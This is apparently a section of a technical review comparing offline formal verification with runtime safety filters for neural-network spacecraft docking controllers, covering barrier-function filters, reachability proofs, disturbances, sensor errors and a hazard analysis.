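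Each extra rule also makes the filter's proof harder, since a single command has to satisfy all the rules at once. In *Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations*, Meinert, Stadler and colleagues (2026) addressed this by using separate filters for a spacecraft that has to capture a tumbling target with a robot arm. Separate quadratic programs handle the spacecraft's path, its orientation and the arm, and each later filter takes the earlier filters' commands as known inputs. The team tested the system in many randomised simulations at different tumbling rates and reported safe operation.

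Giving each spacecraft its own filter can also weaken the guarantee, because a filter on one spacecraft can't choose how the others will move. *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* studied several deputy spacecraft inspecting one chief. In 2,000 random runs, a central filter that chose all the deputies' commands together kept every run safe. When each deputy had its own filter, 181 runs were unsafe and about 91% were safe.

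None of these filters guarantees that the deputy docks, and an optimising filter can even prevent docking. If a keep-out zone lies directly between the deputy and the chief, and the policy commands thrust straight ahead, the closest permitted command removes the forward thrust and leaves nothing to steer the deputy around the zone, so the deputy stops and stays there. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) cites one paper showing that barrier-based quadratic programs can create stable resting points like this, and another that also covers endless cycles.

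The speed limit alone can't stop the deputy in this way, because it always permits at least 0.2 m/s, but it still doesn't ensure a successful docking. In Hamilton and colleagues' task, the limit at the 20-metre docking boundary is 0.241 m/s, but a deputy that crosses the boundary faster than 0.2 m/s counts as crashed. A policy that always flew at the limit would obey the filter's rule and crash every time. Adding a rule for docking speed would fix this case, but guaranteeing that the deputy arrives would still require a proof about the policy that steers it.

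## Offline proof and runtime filter compared

Offline methods can prove that a policy will dock as well as stay safe, which a runtime filter cannot do. So far, such proofs exist only for small networks near the chief or for policies designed to suit the verifier. The table compares the two approaches on the planar docking task.

| | Offline proof | Runtime filter |
|---|---|---|
| What it proves | This network obeys the speed limit; some methods also prove that it docks | Any policy obeys the speed limit once the filter has corrected its commands |
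| Starting states | The chosen initial set | Every state within the speed limit, out to about 11 km |
| Time covered | 40 s in the competition; unlimited for certificates | As long as the filter runs |
| Assumptions | Motion model, state readings and thrusters; the network on board is the one in the proof | Motion model, state readings and thrusters; the filter's code and computer work, and on time |
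| After retraining | Needs a new proof | Proof still holds, but docking needs new tests |
| After a change of mass or thrust | Needs a new proof | Engineers recheck that the thrusters can brake hard enough |
| Onboard computing | None, except to switch between chained certificates | One check at every reading |
| Effect on the flight | None | Corrections can slow, divert or stop the approach |
| When the method fails | "Unknown" before launch: no guarantee and no known fault | No safe command, or a late one, during the flight |

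Engineers get an "unknown" verdict before flight, when they can still try another tool, change the policy or add a filter. The verdict on the competition's docking policy has remained "unknown" since 2022, so a team that wanted to fly it would have to rely on testing, a filter or both. A filter fails in flight, when the deputy needs a command within the second. A safe command always exists if the speed limit is the only rule, but may not exist if several rules apply at once.

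### The case for filters

In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) argue that formal verification of neural networks is impractical for complex spacecraft control because it works only for small state spaces and short time horizons. They recommend testing the policy in stages on the ground, then flying it with a safety filter, which they call a guardrail.

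The docking results support this argument's objection about dimensions more than its objection about time horizons. The proofs for learned docking policies all concern motion in a plane, with four state variables, and the team that developed the lookup-table policies considers higher dimensions its most important remaining challenge. But the lookup-table proof follows the deputy for more than 850 seconds, and the certificates have no time limit. Hobbs and colleagues cite two studies for the restriction, and the result of one, Mandal and colleagues' induction study, also has no time limit, although it proves less than docking.

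A filter's safety proof holds for any network, but the chance of docking still depends on the network being filtered. Some of Hamilton and colleagues' policies docked far less often with a badly designed filter, and others docked reliably only with the filter used in their training.

The filter's advantage looks largest when the policy is retrained. Hobbs and colleagues expect that future spacecraft may receive regular policy updates from the ground or train in orbit. Training in orbit leaves little time to test a new policy before it takes control, so they expect safety to depend heavily on filters and other onboard monitors. An offline proof that took hours on a ground computer would be hard to repeat on the spacecraft.

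The method of Mandal and colleagues partly handles policy updates sent from the ground, because it trains the policy and its certificate together. Their longest chain of certificates took under six hours in its fastest runs, so a new proof could accompany each update if updates were weeks apart. The method doesn't help a team that retrains a large network by ordinary methods and then looks for a proof. A team using a runtime filter must still test whether the new policy docks after each retraining.

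A filter also covers commands that no one foresaw, including those from a damaged network. If radiation altered a stored weight, the deputy would be flying a different policy from the one the offline proof covered. The filter would still correct that policy's commands, unless the same fault had damaged the filter too.

### The case for offline proof

Mandal and colleagues proved that the spacecraft would both dock and stay safe, but only for small networks and starting positions close to the chief. However, no filter in the docking studies offers a comparable guarantee from any starting distance.

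*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter approach in which the main controller carries out the mission and the filter maintains safety. On this view, proving that the deputy will dock matters less than proving that it will stay safe. A deputy that fails to dock can often withdraw to a parking orbit and try again, while a collision may destroy both spacecraft. Engineers could therefore accept statistical evidence for docking and require proof only for safety.

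Repeating a failed docking attempt uses fuel and exposes the spacecraft to the same risks again. The 2022 study of a proposed aircraft test lists an unachieved mission as one of five kinds of accident, partly because the pilots would have to fly again. A filter that kept the deputy safe but prevented docking would cause an accident in that sense.

Another advantage of an offline proof is that nothing overrides the policy in flight. This matters less when the policy is good, because Hamilton and colleagues' switching filters rarely overrode policies that had learned to respect the speed limit. The optimising filters intervened far more often, so an engineer who wants smooth flight should consider the choice of filter as carefully as the choice between a filter and a proof.

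Offline verification can also reveal faults before launch. The best docking example is the starting state from which Mandal and colleagues' original policy moved away from the chief. A filter enforcing only the speed limit would not have prevented this, because the policy stayed within that limit.

Ground testing also finds faults, including some that a proof can't. When Hobbs and colleagues ran a learned attitude controller on the spacecraft's own processor, connected to a simulator, they found an error in the calculation of its pointing commands and saw that it issued commands too often for the spacecraft to settle between manoeuvres. A proof that used the correct formula and assumed the spacecraft would settle in time would have missed both problems. Verifying the model and testing the hardware can find different faults, so both are needed.

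### Disturbances and sensor errors

Both guarantees depend on the accuracy of the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations, the reading of the deputy's state and the thrusters' response to commands. If a thruster stuck at full power in the wrong direction, neither the proved policy's commands nor the filter's corrections would have the expected effect. Engineers can allow for smaller errors if they know how large those errors can be, but the drawbacks of doing so differ between the two methods.

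In a reachability proof, let w be the effect of an unknown disturbance over one second, and e the error in the state that the policy reads. If they lie in known sets W and E, the states after one second are

$$X_{k+1} = \{A s + B\,\pi(s+e) + w \;:\; s \in X_k,\ e \in E,\ w \in W\}$$

The competition's unicycle problem already includes a disturbance of this kind, an unknown acceleration of up to 0.0001 in the problem's units. For a 12 kg deputy, an acceleration of 0.0001 m/s² corresponds to a force of 0.0012 newtons. In the single-axis example, that acceleration adds 0.0001 m/s of uncertainty to the velocity each second. The policy removes a quarter of the velocity every second, which shrinks the accumulated uncertainty by the same fraction, so the total works out to at most 0.0004 m/s. This is small even compared with the benchmark's tightest margin of 0.007 m/s.

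By contrast, a tool that loses the link between velocity and thrust computes a velocity range that grows by a quarter every second. With the same disturbance, the range reaches about ±1.15 m/s after 40 seconds (by calculation), even when the starting velocity is known exactly and the thrust limit is included. Splitting the initial set into smaller boxes doesn't help, because the disturbance adds new uncertainty every second regardless of box size. A tool that needs splitting to prove an undisturbed policy safe could therefore fail once the model includes a disturbance.

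A filter has to leave enough braking in reserve for the worst disturbance. If the unknown acceleration is at most d, and the measured speed and distance can be wrong by e_v and e_r, a simplified form of the barrier condition is

$$\dot{h} + \gamma\,(h - e_v - 2n\,e_r) \ge d$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate of change that the model predicts. A full version would also allow for the effect of sensor errors on that prediction.

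With d at 0.0001 m/s², the filter needs only about 0.0012 newtons more braking near the speed limit. The uncertainty doesn't accumulate, because each reading gives the filter a new state. At 150 metres from the chief, the deputy's thrusters could in principle overcome a disturbance of up to about 0.98 newtons (calculated), nearly the full force of one thruster. On this task, a filter can therefore handle disturbances much more easily than a reachability tool that computes loose sets.

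Sensor errors can affect the filter more than the offline proof. In the equation for the reachable set, the error changes only the policy's command, and the verification tool checks the speed limit against the true state. If the velocity reading is off by 0.01 m/s, a policy that brakes with −3v newtons applies thrust that is off by 0.03 newtons. At the benchmark's top starting velocity, it would still apply at least 0.81 newtons per axis instead of 0.84, far more braking than the deputy needs.

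The filter has only measurements, so it must treat the deputy as moving 0.01 m/s faster than measured. This lowers the usable speed limit throughout the flight. From the nearest corner, the fastest permitted approach takes about 354 seconds instead of 340 (calculated). The offline proof starts from true states, so it also avoids the filter's problem at the tightest start, where the 0.01 m/s measurement error is larger than the margin.

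Certificates are also sensitive to these errors. To include a disturbance, a verifier would need to show that the certificate's value falls at every step for every allowed value of w and e. The docking certificates guarantee a decrease of only 10⁻⁷ per step, which even a small disturbance might cancel. Engineers would probably have to train for a larger decrease, and the decrease condition was already the hardest to achieve.

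Some offline methods can handle more than bounded disturbance forces and sensor errors. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* treats delays, actuator limits and unmodelled motion as an unknown block attached to the loop. The proof covers every block whose inputs and outputs satisfy certain inequalities. The size of the largest matrix in the control analysis depends on the widths of the network's last two layers, not on its depth. The bound still doesn't prove that the deputy obeys the speed limit.

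### Filtering only where the policy is unproved

An engineer could filter the policy's commands only in states that a safety proof does not cover. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* describes one such method, verification-guided shielding by Corsi and colleagues, which uses verification before deployment to find the regions that need a filter.

The quarter of the competition's initial set that JuliaReach proved safe could serve as such a region. The policy has no memory and the equations of motion don't change with time, so the proof guarantees safety for 40 seconds after every reading inside that set. The filter could stay off after such a reading, but it would have to come on before the 40 seconds ended unless another reading fell inside the set.

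However, this would change little with a switching filter. The top speed in the proved quarter is about 0.198 m/s, and one second of full thrust on both axes can add at most about 0.118 m/s. The total is still below the lowest speed limit there, about 0.403 m/s. By this calculation, a switching filter that looks one second ahead never intervenes in this region anyway.

An optimising filter is more restrictive. For a deputy at the nearest corner moving inwards at the quarter's top speed, a filter with a gain of 0.1 per second would cut any combined inward push above about 0.34 newtons (calculated). Turning the filter off would avoid some unnecessary corrections, but only in the early part of the approach.

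A certificate provides a more useful region, because the deputy stays in it until it docks. A team could fly the deputy from a hundred metres away with a large learned policy and a filter, stop it within 11 metres of the chief on each axis, and then hand over to Mandal and colleagues' chain of certified policies. The filter would keep the deputy within the speed limit on the first leg, and the certificates would guarantee docking on the second. This would use each method where the evidence for it is strongest, but the deputy's arrival at the handover point would still be unproved, and the extra stop would take time.

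### Reachability in flight

A filter could also run a reachability tool on board and let the policy continue only if the computed set stays safe for the next few seconds. The tool would start from the deputy's current state instead of a large initial set, which removes much of the difficulty of the offline problem.

If the navigation system estimates each position coordinate to within a metre and each velocity component to within 0.01 m/s, the possible states form a box the same size as the small one that JuliaReach proved safe in the early competitions. In 2023, that proof took about half a second and covered 40 seconds of flight. A five-second look-ahead has an eighth as many control steps, so if each step takes the same time, it might take around 0.06 seconds on similar hardware. A space processor would be slower, and further sensor errors during those five seconds would enlarge the set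 of possible states.

A longer look-ahead would bring only a modest benefit for the speed limit alone, because a filter needs to look only one second ahead and already has the policy's command for that second. It would be more useful with a keep-out zone, because a deputy can be outside the zone and still be moving too fast to avoid entering it. The filter would also have to check that a backup controller could keep the deputy safe, starting from any state the policy might leave it in.

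### Checking certificates during the flight

A certificate that is too large to verify everywhere may still be checkable near the deputy. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* tests this idea on a satellite rendezvous with six state variables and a control interval of 0.1 seconds. The monitor doesn't need access to the policy, only limits on its commands. At each reading it works as follows:

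1. It encloses every state the spacecraft could reach within the look-ahead time under any allowed command.
2. If no unsafe state is in that region, the flight continues.
3. Otherwise, it finds the certificate's boundary between the current state and the unsafe one. The certificate is a ReLU network, so it is linear within each of many small pieces of the state space, and the monitor checks the safety conditions piece by piece.
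4. If a condition fails, it issues a warning and can trigger a backup controller.

The runtime filter's guarantee depends on timing. If the backup needs h seconds to act and the readings are ε seconds apart, each check has to cover the next h + 2ε seconds and finish within ε seconds. Otherwise, the spacecraft could leave the checked region before the next check finishes.

In the experiments, the monitor's checks took less than 16 milliseconds on average for look-aheads of up to 20 seconds. An offline tool had run for two hours without determining whether one of the same certificates, a network with eight layers of 16 neurons, was valid. The monitor has an easier task because it checks only whether the certificate is valid near the current flight. Its reported times are also averages, but the guarantee requires every check to finish on time. According to the paper, checks near the certificate's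 boundary could take longer, and a warning there might come too late for the backup.

How far the monitor looks ahead affects how often it reports a violation. For a 16-layer certificate that the offline tool had already shown to be invalid, the monitor found a violation in 5 of 323 runs with a 4-second look-ahead and in 181 runs with a 20-second look-ahead. Many of the extra violations may lie in places the spacecraft would never have visited. A mission that switched to its backup after each warning would be safe but might rarely finish its approach under the learned policy.

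Engineers could also use Mandal and colleagues' docking certificates in flight, to test the assumptions behind the proof. Mandal and colleagues proved that the certificate's value V must fall at every reading until the deputy docks, as long as the model is right. If V rises in flight, then the readings, the thrusters or the equations must be wrong, or the deputy has left the proved region. Evaluating V takes only about a thousand multiplications. Engineers would need to choose a tolerance for sensor noise, which could easily hide a decrease of 10⁻⁷.

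### Proving the filtered loop

The most complete way to combine the two methods is to treat the policy and the filter as one controller and prove that it docks. The filter's own proof already establishes safety, so only liveness, meaning that the spacecraft eventually docks, remains to be proved. Such a proof would be especially useful for policies that have come to depend on their filters, because a proof about the policy alone would not cover how the two behave together.

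A switching filter would probably be easier to include in an offline proof than an optimising filter. The verification tool would split each set of states into those where the policy keeps control and those where the backup takes over, then follow both parts. With a simple backup and straight-line approximations of the speed limit, a verifier such as Marabou could represent the whole controller using linear pieces. An optimising filter would need further approximations because its correction depends on the direction of the velocity.

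The repaired lookup-table policies resemble a filtered loop, except that ReachECO made the corrections once, on the ground, so the spacecraft doesn't need to run a filter. Retraining a repaired policy would mean repeating all the work, whereas retraining a policy that has a separate filter would invalidate only the proof of docking.

### A hazard analysis of a filtered network

A filter's safety proof holds only if its inputs arrive, its code works and its output reaches the thrusters. In a 2022 study, Hobbs and colleagues examined what happens when these assumptions fail in a hypothetical aircraft test. A neural network flies a wingman into formation with a piloted lead aircraft, while an optimising filter enforces a minimum separation and keeps the wingman inside permitted airspace.

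The team used systems-theoretic process analysis, a method for finding unsafe interactions between components as well as broken parts. For each signal, analysts ask how it could cause harm if a component sent it in the wrong situation, failed to send it, sent it too early or too late, or kept sending it for too long or too short a time. They then write requirements to prevent each case. The table gives some of the team's results, with possible docking equivalents in the last column.

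| Failure | Requirement for the aircraft | Possible docking equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Implausible state reading | Compare it with past readings and the aircraft's limits; warn the pilot | Compare it with the motion that the equations predict |
| No command from the network | Use its last command, or continue the current manoeuvre if there is none | Coast, and brake if the speed limit requires it |
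| No safe command found | Warn the pilot | Start a prepared withdrawal |
| Filter finishes too late | Compute the answer within part of each control interval | Finish well within one second |
| Mismatched units | Use the units that the next component expects | Don't send an acceleration where the thrusters expect a force |
| Filter switched on in an unsafe state | Check the state first and warn the crew | Check that the deputy is within the speed limit |

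The units requirement would guard against the misprinted thrust limit in Hamilton and colleagues' paper. A mathematical proof of the filter wouldn't catch that mistake unless it also covered the code and its interfaces.

The analysis relies heavily on the safety pilot on board. If the filter fails, the pilot takes control, and can also check the instruments against the view from the window. A separate monitor hands over control if the aircraft leaves a restricted range of flight conditions. An uncrewed deputy has none of these safeguards unless engineers provide replacements, such as an independent navigation sensor and a withdrawal manoeuvre that works without the main computer, though even withdrawing to a parking orbit needs working thrusters.

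The aircraft filter also ignores the lead aircraft's jet wash, which could make the wingman lose control, so the analysts leave this hazard to the safety pilot. Similarly, a docking deputy that brakes on approach fires its exhaust towards the chief, and a speed-limit filter doesn't account for this. An offline proof of the speed limit would miss it too, since both methods can protect only against hazards that someone has specified.

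Hobbs and colleagues call their requirements early research, and the study includes no flight results. It also leaves designers to set some numbers, including acceptable rates of missed dangers and false alarms. A docking filter's actual rates would depend mostly on navigation quality, because the speed rule itself is exact.

### Learned controllers in orbit

Hobbs and colleagues describe learned controllers that have flown on spacecraft in orbit, but so far these have controlled attitude, not approach and docking. They note that attitude control is simpler to learn and safer to test. A pointing error can interrupt power or communications, but operators can usually manage that risk more easily than the risk of a bad thrust command.

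Their own team flew a reinforcement-learned controller on a 6U CubeSat, a small standardised satellite. The network chose pointing directions that kept a sensor aimed at its target while staying at least 45 degrees from the Sun. Before the flight, the team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests with the flight processor and eight that included attitude-control hardware. The controller behaved in orbit much as it had on the ground. They describe assurance based on these tests and on monitoring, not on a formal proof of the network. They left the filter's flight performance for a later publication.

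They also describe a watchdog called BetterNet, which uses activity inside the network to predict how well the controller will meet its requirements. They applied it to data from the flight. The performance it predicted began to fall at about 900 seconds, and the satellite stopped meeting its pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds. The controller had turned the satellite away from the target to avoid the Sun, which was the correct response to conflicting goals. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one event and the prediction is statistical.

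A watchdog of this kind could partly fill the gap left by a docking filter. The filter would enforce the speed limit while the watchdog estimated whether the deputy was still likely to dock, so operators could switch to a conventional controller before the approach failed. The watchdog would not replace a proof of docking, and its predictions would be least reliable in conditions unlike those in its training data. BetterNet also reports how unusual the current conditions are, so operators can judge when to trust its predictions less.

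For future missions, Hobbs and colleagues recommend running many quick simulations first, then processor tests of timing and interfaces, and finally hardware tests of the riskiest cases or the final design. They also want operators' trust to match the system's actual performance, citing a 2025 US Defense Department guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems. They mention the University of Würzburg's learned attitude controller, which made news in November 2025 for its flight in orbit, but don't say how its developers assured it.
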